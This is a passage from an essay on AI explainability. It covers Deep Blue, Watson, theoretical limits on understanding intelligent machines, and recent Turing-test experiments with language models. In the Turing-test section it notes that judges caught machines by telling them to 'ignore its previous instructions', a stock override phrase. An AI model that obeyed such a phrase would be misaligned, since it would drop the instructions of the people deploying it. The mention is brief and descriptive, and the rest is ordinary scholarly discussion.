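Crafty's result does weaken the accusation of cheating, since it shows that a program can find the move without a grandmaster's help. Campbell and colleagues also mention a feature of the evaluation function that was critically important in this game. A rook usually earns more points when no pawn of its own side blocks its file. But the program gave a rook about half the points for an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file. This would help explain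 why Deep Blue's play seemed so far-sighted. A week after the match, Kasparov wrote that he had never expected a computer to foresee the long-term consequences of its decisions so well.

Kasparov had asked to see the logs. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM released them only after it had decommissioned the machine, and it refused him a rematch. Campbell told Scientific American that the team had achieved its goal and it was time to move on. Deep Blue was more opaque to Kasparov than to its builders. In the case of the bishop move, this was because IBM had a partial explanation on file and didn't show it to him, not because the machine was complex.

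### A move with no chess reason

Deep Blue made another strange move at the end of the first game, when it was clearly losing, because a bug made it play a random move. Campbell told Foo that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then at the last second switched to a different one, which was so bad that the team resigned at once. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic behind it.

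Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, had already described this bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. As a participant in Hyatt's discussion quotes him, the bug made Deep Blue move a rook to d1 instead of f5. The same bug, which involved how the program managed its time, had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match. Joe Hoane, the third designer, fixed it that night. The story became widely known only in 2012, when the statistician Nate Silver published his interview with Campbell in *The Signal and the Noise*. Silver argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence because he took it for "a sign of superior intelligence", a phrase quoted by Boyd, a broadcaster at the University of Houston.

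Some popular accounts mixed up the two games. TIME suggested that the bug caused the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, but he suspected cheating because of the second game, and Hoane had fixed the bug by then. In *Wired*, the journalist Klint Finley took a grandmaster's praise for a refined move that defended "while ahead" and applied it to the bug, although Deep Blue was far behind when the bug occurred. Finley also reports that, according to Silver's interview, the machine couldn't select a move and picked one at random. According to both Hsu's book and Campbell's interview with Foo, however, Deep Blue already had a move but played a different one.

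Two of the three designers describe the bug, which is good evidence that it existed, but there is much less evidence that it made Kasparov lose the match. Campbell presented this as a theory and said he didn't know if it was true. Kasparov, speaking through Greengard, called the theory ridiculous. A week after the match, he had written that the second game was the one that "left a scar" in his memory. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, also thought that Kasparov had defeated himself, but blamed his awe at the machine's calculating ability and pointed to his needless resignation in the second game.

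The bug shows how a good account of the procedure can suggest the wrong reason for an output. Someone who knew only that Deep Blue searched the tree and played the best move it found would conclude that it had found some advantage in the rook move. Hyatt knew far more, yet he at first dismissed as nonsense the idea that the move was random. According to another participant, he offered an analysis in which the rook move might have been the best one for a machine that searched incredibly deep. He changed his mind after someone quoted Hsu's book. The true reason was short, and the designers could check it by correcting the program, but it concerned an error in the program and had nothing to do with chess.

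People can explain Deep Blue's procedure, but not the complete reason for a typical move, which is far too large for anyone to check. People who had the log and knew how to read it could find a partial reason, such as why Deep Blue preferred one move to another. They could make sense of the scores because the designers had chosen and named the patterns. That is not true of AlphaZero, a later program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In his Scientific American interview, Campbell called neural networks "very black box", but he did not say that about Deep Blue, which he had helped to build.

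### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and the contestants race to buzz in and say what it describes. David Ferrucci's team built Watson to play this game and called its design DeepQA.

Suppose the clue is "In 1950, this British mathematician proposed a test for machines." Watson would first analyse the clue's grammar to work out what sort of thing it asks for (a mathematician) and what else it mentions (a date, a nationality and a test). It would then search a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, with no internet connection during the game, and collect many possible answers, perhaps including Alan Turing and Max Newman.

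Next, Watson searched for evidence for and against each candidate. For example, it might put Turing's name into the clue and search for passages that supported the resulting statement. Many separate programs then scored this evidence, giving each candidate hundreds of scores. One program could count the words that a passage shared with the clue, another could compare their grammatical structure, and others could check whether the dates agreed or whether the candidate was the right type of answer. Finally, Watson combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, and it pressed the buzzer if the highest confidence was high enough.

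Some of Watson's scoring programs used the grammar of the clue. Others fit the description given by the sceptic in the online exchange, who had said that Watson couldn't parse English and just looked for concepts that appeared near each other.

Engineers designed the stages, but logistic regression determined how much each score counted. The engineers ran Watson on thousands of old clues whose answers they knew, and used the regression to find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. To calculate its confidence in a candidate, Watson multiplied each score by its weight and added the results to a fixed number called the intercept. It then converted the total, x, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x).

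Here is an invented example with only two scores. One measures how well the passages support the candidate and has a weight of 2. The other measures how well the candidate fits the description "mathematician" and has a weight of 1.5. The intercept is −2.

| Candidate | Passage score | Type score | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 0.9 | 0.6 | −2 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 0.7 | about 0.67 |
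| Newman | 0.2 | 0.9 | −2 + 0.4 + 1.35 = −0.25 | about 0.44 |

Turing wins, beating Newman by 0.95, because the passages put him 1.4 ahead and the type score puts him only 0.45 behind. If Newman's passage score had been above 0.675, and everything else had stayed the same, Watson would have chosen Newman. Knowing why Watson chose an answer, and what would have changed it, is the kind of understanding that Weld and Bansal ask for. Here that understanding came from a machine-learning algorithm, so the sceptic was wrong to suggest that learning always produces a black box.

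He was right, though, that with hundreds of scores it is often hard to say why the weights have the values they do. If two scoring programs measure almost the same thing, for example, training might give one a large weight and the other almost none, and a slightly different set of old clues could reverse this. Anyone could still repeat the arithmetic exactly, but a single weight would be a poor guide to how much that kind of evidence matters. The scores also need explaining. To find out why a passage score was 0.9, someone has to look at the passages and at how the program compared them with the clue.

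A week before the televised match, Raschke's *Transparency in artificial intelligence* quoted a New York Times report that Ferrucci's team, which built Watson, reviewed each practice game to trace how and why Watson had gone wrong. Ferrucci wouldn't discuss the findings on the record because he was afraid that human opponents would study the subjects Watson was bad at. IBM also made Watson's practice opponents sign agreements not to discuss its strengths and weaknesses. As with Deep Blue's logs, IBM kept a partial explanation from the people about to play against the machine.

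### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson made its best-known mistake on the last clue of the first televised game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human contestants correctly answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

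Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 14 per cent, with Chicago second at about 11 per cent. It would not have pressed the buzzer on an ordinary clue, but every contestant has to answer the final clue. Watson had bet just $947 of its more than $36,000.

Ferrucci gave several reasons for the mistake. Watson had learned from old games to give little weight to a category's title, because it often doesn't describe the answer. The answer to a clue under "U.S. Cities" could be the canal that made Rochester grow. The clue itself didn't specify that the answer was an American city. There are also places called Toronto in the United States, and the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. Ferrucci's colleague Chris Welty suggested that Watson might have failed to parse the second half of the clue, which leaves out the word "airport".

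These explanations are compatible, but some are easier to establish than others. Watson's developers could look up how much weight it gave to category titles. It is harder to tell whether the baseball team or the missing word made the difference. To find out, the developers could have added "this U.S. city" to the clue, or put "airport" back into the second half, and run Watson again to see whether Chicago came first. With the two cities only three points apart, several small changes might each have been enough to put Chicago first. The answer would then have no single reason, just as several small groups of voters can each claim to have decided a close election.

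Watson's makers could explain its whole procedure, including how it got its weights, although they couldn't always say why a particular weight was right. They could also find partial reasons for its answers and test those reasons by changing the clue. The television audience could do neither, but if IBM had published the scores and weights, the final step of the comparison between Toronto and Chicago would have fitted on a few pages. The equivalent comparison for one of Deep Blue's moves would have covered billions of positions, even though the sceptic thought that people understood Deep Blue and not Watson.

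## Is there a reason in principle why humans could not understand such a machine?

Deep Blue played chess and Watson answered quiz clues, but neither could hold a conversation. Someone may therefore accept that people can explain a good deal about both machines, yet believe that nobody could explain one that passes the Turing test, because general intelligence must be too complicated for us. The historian of technology George Dyson gave the best-known version of this belief in his book *Turing's Cathedral* (quoted in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*). He calls it the paradox of artificial intelligence, that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

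Dyson later turned the paradox into a law, and in 2019 he published an essay called *The Third Law*. According to bobmorris.biz's *George Dyson on three laws of artificial intelligence*, he credits the other two laws to the cybernetician Ross Ashby and the mathematician John von Neumann. Ashby's law is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Von Neumann's is that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself.

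### What Dyson's law assumes

Dyson's law holds if the simplest system that behaves intelligently is more complicated than the most complicated system people can understand. This comparison needs a single scale of complexity, and it isn't obvious that one scale would work for both systems. Nobody has measured the complexity of either one.

A thing can look complicated but be simple to describe. Mathematicians measure how complex a thing is to describe by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would print it out. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, a shape that a few lines of code can draw even though its edge shows new swirls however far you zoom in.

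Learning programs can be short too. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) point out in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that a completely general one fits easily into 100 lines of Python. With infinite computing power and enough data, it would eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. A student could understand this program, and it would presumably behave very intelligently, but nobody can run it. Like Blockhead's look-up table, it shows that simplicity is compatible with intelligent behaviour. Dyson's law can therefore only be about machines that somebody could build, and for those it is a guess about how much complexity intelligence requires.

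The law also depends on who has to understand the machine. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but nobody concludes that airliners are beyond human understanding. Similarly, a whole field of science might work out over a century what no one person could keep in mind at once.

Von Neumann's law would support Dyson's if understanding something required a complete model of it, but we can explain how a calculator works without describing every voltage in it. To show that humans could not understand an intelligent machine, someone would have to say what understanding requires and prove that humans can't meet that requirement.

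### The Comprehensibility Theorem

According to *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), Arthur Charlesworth, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Richmond, tried to formalise the question of whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence. He published a theorem on the question in a logic journal in 2006 and later explained it to AI researchers.

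The theorem is about halting problems, which are questions about whether a particular program will eventually stop or run for ever. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives the example of a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The program, which needs fewer than two dozen lines, tries every combination of numbers up to 3, then up to 4, then up to 5, and so on, and stops if it finds one that works. It runs for ever if Fermat was right, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that he was.

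Charlesworth's theorem concerns any agent A, such as a person, a team or a robot, and any software S that tries to solve halting problems. Roughly, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right or wrong, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems.

The idea behind the proof is to write a program, D, that asks S whether D will halt and then does the opposite. There are three possibilities:

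| What S answers about D | What D then does | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "It halts" | Runs for ever | It does not halt |
| "It does not halt" | Halts | It halts |
| Nothing | Waits for ever | It does not halt |

Whatever S does, it fails to give the correct answer. But if A can prove how S will respond to the question about D, A can find the correct answer in the table and so solve a halting problem that S can't. Charlesworth warns that this sketch is not a proof, because loose reasoning about self-reference easily produces paradoxes. In the actual theorem, every deduction about S must be a formal proof in a system that extends ordinary arithmetic.

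The theorem implies that if S can solve every halting problem that A can solve, then A can't make all the deductions required to understand S. In particular, no agent can fully understand, in this sense, a program that gives exactly the answers the agent would give, such as a perfect copy of itself. The theorem does not rule out understanding S in general.

Philosophers and mathematicians had tried to draw conclusions like this from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but the theorems apply only to consistent systems of formal rules. A formal system with a single contradiction can prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. The argument therefore works for humans only if we never contradict ourselves. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants misjudged magnitudes by roughly 30,000 per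 cent.

His own theorem allows for people like this. It treats an agent as just a list of questions and the agent's first answer to each. A has to be right about S, but it can make infinitely many mistakes about everything else. S can also be a very poor judge of halting problems, since the proof doesn't require even 1 per cent of its answers to be correct.

### From programs to people

The theorem is about software, so Charlesworth needs another premise to apply it to a human mind. He adapts one from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1973 that a person doesn't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer by expressing it as an algorithm. Charlesworth's version, which he calls Knuth's thesis, is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

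Suppose Knuth's thesis is true, so that fully understanding you requires a program that accurately simulates you. If no such program exists, nobody can fully understand you. If one does exist, you can't make the necessary deductions about it, by the Comprehensibility Theorem. Either way, you can't fully understand yourself. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. He has since proved a related theorem that doesn't require the agent to supply any proofs: for every agent, either no computer can accurately simulate its answers, or there is a specific halting problem that it can't answer correctly.

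If a machine passes the Turing test, its program already exists. What matters then is whether the machine is at least as good as its makers at halting problems, and the test doesn't require it to be. If a judge asked whether some complicated program halts, the machine could reply that it has no idea, as most people would. Constructing the theorem's problematic question also requires the machine's own code, which the judge never sees.

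The makers are also likely to be a team of people with computers, and Charlesworth's agent can be such a team. If the machine only imitates one ordinary person, the team can probably solve some halting problems that the machine can't, and then the theorem doesn't stop the team from understanding the machine. The theorem would matter more for a machine that could do all the mathematics humanity can. Even then, it would rule out only a complete set of proofs about the machine's answers to halting problems.

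Full understanding in this sense is also much more than people usually ask for. A student can follow every line of the Fermat program in an afternoon and explain exactly what it does at each step. But until the 1990s, nobody could have proved that it would run for ever. It would be odd to say that the student doesn't understand the program just because they can't deduce this important fact about its behaviour.

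Charlesworth acknowledges that his Comprehensibility Theorem seems to restrict only an agent's ability to understand itself by deduction. He adds that Gödel's result looked just as narrow in 1931, when the only known unprovable statements were about the logical systems themselves, but that mathematicians later found unprovable statements in ordinary mathematics. Someone might extend Charlesworth's theorem in a similar way, but nobody has yet, and the possibility alone is no reason to think that humans could not understand a conversational machine.

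### Machines that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same kind of self-reference to compare what a machine can work out with what people can. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* proves that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

They define the properties strictly. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, although it may say "don't know". It is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too. It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. They may assume this because of a proof or years of testing, and they may be wrong. "Trusted" therefore describes what people believe about the system, not whether it deserves their trust or whether they know how it works.

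Suppose the system's job is to certify programs that always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes another program and a record of the system's work on that program. If the record is genuine and ends with a certificate, G runs the certified program and returns an output different from that program's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If the system is accurate, G always halts, because G runs only programs that halt. But an accurate system can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself along with the record of that certification, and G would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. Yet anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that G always halts.

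The people in this story know something about the machine that the machine can't prove, which is almost the opposite of being unable to understand it. They have this advantage because they assume the system is accurate. If it makes mistakes, their proof fails.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give only roughly correct probabilities. They stress that these are worst-case results, and that a system that fails on G might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A machine can also pass the Turing test without being accurate in their sense. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue gets an addition wrong, and a machine that never made a false claim might well reveal that it is a machine.

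### Yampolskiy's argument from compression

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a limit that doesn't depend on the halting problem. He claims that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation, which he calls incomprehensibility.

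Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or refuse the loan. The lender could explain a refusal by listing all hundred facts and all the network's weights, but this would be useless to the applicant. The lender could instead mention only the one or two most important facts, but Yampolskiy considers this inaccurate because the other facts also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

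To show that the problem is general, he compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. He argues that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. No compression method can shorten every file, so some decisions will have no such explanation.

The claim about compression is correct, and we can prove it by counting. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. If a method shortened all eight, at least two would become the same string, and nobody could tell which original to restore.

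There are 2^N strings of N bits. To save at least k bits, a method has to turn a string into one with at most N − k bits, and there are only 2^(N−k+1) − 1 such strings. Dividing by 2^N shows that the method can shorten less than a fraction 2^(1−k) of all N-bit strings by k bits or more. For k = 10, this is fewer than 1 in 512, even for files a million bits long.

But these are proportions of all possible strings, nearly all of which look like random noise. Ordinary software can shorten a page of English considerably, because English is full of patterns. A trained neural network isn't a random string either, since training adjusts its weights to fit patterns in the data. The count covers all strings together, so we would have to study a particular network to find out how much its description could be shortened.

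A short description might not help anyway. Turing's Manchester program was tiny, but he thought its replies would baffle anyone. People often need a longer explanation, with examples and intermediate steps, rather than a compressed one.

The larger weakness in Yampolskiy's argument is that an explanation can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600, and an applicant scores 580 but would have scored 640 if she had not missed a payment last year. "You would have got the loan if you had not missed that payment" mentions only one of the hundred facts, but it is exactly true. The features of a neural network affect each other in complicated ways, so nobody may be able to work this out from the weights. The lender can still check it by changing that one fact and running the network again. The explanation would mislead the applicant only if she took it to mean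 that nothing else mattered.

### Explanations too hard for people

Yampolskiy begins his case for incomprehensibility with the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision would prove the decision correct. For example, a chess machine could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. But such proofs can be too long for anyone to check. Deep Blue, for instance, searched billions of positions to choose a single move. If understanding a decision requires a complete proof, there are clearly some decisions humans cannot understand.

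He then uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some decisions have no explanation. He matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and some true conjectures have no proof. He admits that this matching needn't preserve what the decisions are about.

A more basic problem is that the reason a machine did something may have nothing to do with whether it was right. Nobody could have proved that the rook move caused by Deep Blue's bug was correct, but the machine's designers could still explain it. Whenever a computer finishes a calculation, the record of its steps proves that the program produces that output. The record may be far too long to read, but it always exists, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for any output.

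Yampolskiy also compares the gap between a superintelligence and adult humans to the gap between adults and small children, who get a simplified story about where babies come from. He expects any concept that requires an IQ above 250 to be out of reach, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against each other and don't measure how difficult a concept is. People also get around the limits of their memory by writing things down, dividing up the work and using computers. In 1976, mathematicians first proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check many cases. A person can understand how that proof works without checking every case.

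The comparison with children may be right about some ideas, but it is an analogy, and it concerns machines far more intelligent than people. A machine could pass the Turing test without being that intelligent.

### Reasons to expect an answer

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked in 2010 whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or whether intelligence is inevitably a collection of special tricks. They call this the intelligibility of intelligence. The AI pioneer John McCarthy expected something like physics, and said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". Others have compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

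Salamon and colleagues cite research showing that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and between species. This suggests that intelligence isn't a collection of unrelated tricks. If it were, a bigger brain of the same design would be of little use, just as copying the first half of a phone book doesn't give you the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to invent.

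Salamon and colleagues also mention evidence against intelligibility. Human brains are much better at seeing and navigating than at long mental arithmetic, so specific abilities seem to evolve more easily than general ones. Human societies became more capable through broad ideas such as the scientific method, but also through countless special techniques such as potato farming. A theorem by Manuel Blum suggests that for some physical processes, there may be no faster way to predict the result than to let the process run, though people might still be able to explain how such a process works. They conclude that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility, but call this conclusion extremely preliminary.

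Neural networks have since made Salamon and colleagues' question harder to answer. Engineers have improved language models largely by making similar networks bigger and training them on more data, as we would expect if simple principles can produce much of intelligence. But these networks are mostly black boxes, which is what Salamon and colleagues expected if intelligence turned out to be relatively unintelligible. Both observations fit together if simple principles of learning can produce a machine that is too complicated to understand easily.

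Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against developing superintelligent AI, are more confident. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that scientists will probably be able to understand intelligence eventually but are nowhere near doing so now. They note that people have often mistaken what they didn't yet understand for something nobody could understand. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry.

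This record is encouraging, but we tend to remember the mysteries that somebody solved. Mathematicians have also proved that some things are impossible, such as writing a program that can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares's better argument is that intelligence shows regularities. Fire burns in much the same way in many places, which was a clue that there was something to discover about it, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers have no deeper explanation. Likewise, the genes that gave people brains for making stone axes also enabled them to invent nuclear reactors, although evolution never selected anyone for designing one. Something in those brains must work for many different problems. On a smaller scale, some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again, which suggests that a stable process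 in the brain produces it.

The explanation may still be too long for us to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that large language models may have no description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network. They think we could understand such a system the way we understand fire. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, though nobody can predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away.

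They also compare this to the differential in a car, the set of gears that lets the wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic can explain precisely how the gears turn while their teeth fit together, and it is clear where that explanation stops working. It won't predict what happens when the teeth wear down, as a simulation of every atom might. This standard is more useful than Yampolskiy's because it specifies what an incomplete explanation needs to be good.

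In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that researchers in the 1980s sometimes printed all the weights of a small network that had gone wrong and studied them until they found the problem. This shows that people can sometimes learn why a network behaves as it does by studying its weights, but not that the same approach would work for a network with billions of them.

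### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can use the self-taught chess program AlphaZero to test whether people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do. If Dyson's law applied to all the concepts in such a system, even the best human players should be unable to learn them.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have, but that this knowledge is within human grasp.

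The results show that this kind of learning is possible, but four people are too few to predict how well it would work for other players. The four were also among the best in the world, so an ordinary club player might not understand the same ideas. The researchers taught only the concepts they had managed to extract, so AlphaZero may have others that nobody could extract or learn.

A grandmaster who finds the right move more often has learned something from the machine, but may not be able to put it into words. Even a player who could state the concept might not know why AlphaZero chose a particular move, since the choice might depend on several concepts and a good deal of search. This kind of learning is also unusually easy to measure in chess, because some moves are clearly better than others. It would be much harder to test people on what a machine has learned about conversation.

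## How much can be explained about the language models that now pass versions of the test?

AlphaZero can only play board games, while the machines that converse well enough to pass versions of the Turing test are large language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text and then write new text one small piece at a time. Their makers know how they built the models and can read every number inside them. But if Dyson's law holds, it should still be very hard to explain why a model gave a particular reply.

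### Judges who picked the machine

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by two cognitive scientists, first reported in 2025 and published with a longer follow-up in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. A typical game had only eight messages.

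The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMA-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMA a persona, that of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked the machine as the human this often:

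| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the actual person, significantly more than half the time. They couldn't reliably tell LLaMA with the persona from a person. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges weren't just guessing, and its low score shows that judges could usually spot a weak machine.

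In the follow-up, 205 people played 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to GPT-5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of its games and LLaMA in 56 per cent, but ELIZA in only 17 per cent.

Few judges asked the kind of question Turing imagined. In the five-minute games, they made small talk 61 per cent of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning 12 per cent of the time. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also did well when they judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

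### What counts as a pass

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) claimed that the program Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in five-minute chats and convinced 33 per cent of the judges. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 per cent, based on Turing's prediction. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and other experts rejected the claim, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

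Goostman, which did well in a weak version of the test, was also fairly easy to explain. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the psychologist Gary Marcus describes its replies as largely canned and quotes an earlier analysis of its ploys, such as changing the subject when it couldn't respond sensibly.

Jones and Bergen set a higher bar than the organisers in 2014, since their machines had to win about half of their games against real people. But Turing asked a slightly different question, whether judges would be wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, therefore ran both games, 37 times each, with no time limit. Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 games, or 43 per cent. When GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played against a person, they were right in 36 of the 37.

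Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim that language models have passed the test, and suggest that short time limits may explain the reported passes. Their results don't support this explanation very well, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Their games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, close to the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 fooled most of its judges. The choice of model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang.

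The man-and-woman game also gives a rough way to apply Turing's criterion to the newer models. Judges in that game were wrong 57 per cent of the time. In the 15-minute games, judges were wrong about GPT-5 59 per cent of the time and about LLaMA 56 per cent of the time. The judges were different people in different countries, so a difference of a point or two means little, but both models' rates are very close to the rate in the man-and-woman game.

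Most of these judges spoke English, the language in which models have the most text to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from formal Finnish. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of these judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Those who relied on the witness's language, such as colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

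Thirty-six games are too few to prove that judges can't tell the difference. Judges who would be right about two times in three over a longer series could still have produced this result. The researchers also told the model roughly how many words the human had written in each answer, which removed one possible clue. But they had ChatGPT write its own prompt, including its persona, from the instructions meant for human players. Bergen had said that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes, and the Finnish experiment suggests that this weakness is disappearing.

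Machines still do much worse when they have to speak rather than type. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system in English to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers. There are also stricter versions of the typed test, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass one by 2029. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges interview the machine and three people for two hours each.

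Marcus thinks that fooling untrained judges for a few minutes proves little, because the test measures how gullible people are. He adds that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o without the persona did score lower, but only by two percentage points, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4.5 without the persona scored higher than ELIZA. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces the complaint about gullibility to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and argues that the complaint doesn't fit the logic of Turing's paper.

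Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't by themselves make a machine win, though they might make it lose, since it has to seem more human than a real person. That doesn't follow, because a judge who takes slang as a sign of humanity may well prefer a slangy machine to a person who writes carefully. The Finnish judges made much the same mistake. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play the same character.

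The philosopher William Rapaport, in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), prefers to ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges. He also distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing by experts. Language models have now passed several typed tests of the friendlier kind, with judges who had no special training, but specialists did not question them for hours in any of these experiments.

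### From the weights to a reply

A few paragraphs are enough to describe the procedure these models follow. Rapaport defines a language model as a neural network that uses a design called the transformer and is trained only to predict text. The program first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can take in information from the noun it refers to. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron, is a small neural network that transforms each list separately.

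The model uses the last list to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with score z has a probability of e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the tokens. The program usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the conversation and starts again.

During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The procedure is designed to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns a program that continues any text into one that converses.

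Meta has published the roughly 405 billion weights of LLaMA-3.1-405B. Reading one every second without stopping would take a person about 12,800 years. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its GPT models. It has also withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that did best in the experiment, so outsiders can no longer put new questions to it.

Suppose a judge asks where the witness grew up, and the model replies "ohio lol". The account of the procedure explains how the program produced this reply, but it would explain "idaho" equally well. If the two states had similar probabilities, part of the reason for Ohio may be chance. Someone who saved the random numbers could reproduce the reply exactly and still not know why Ohio was a likely answer.

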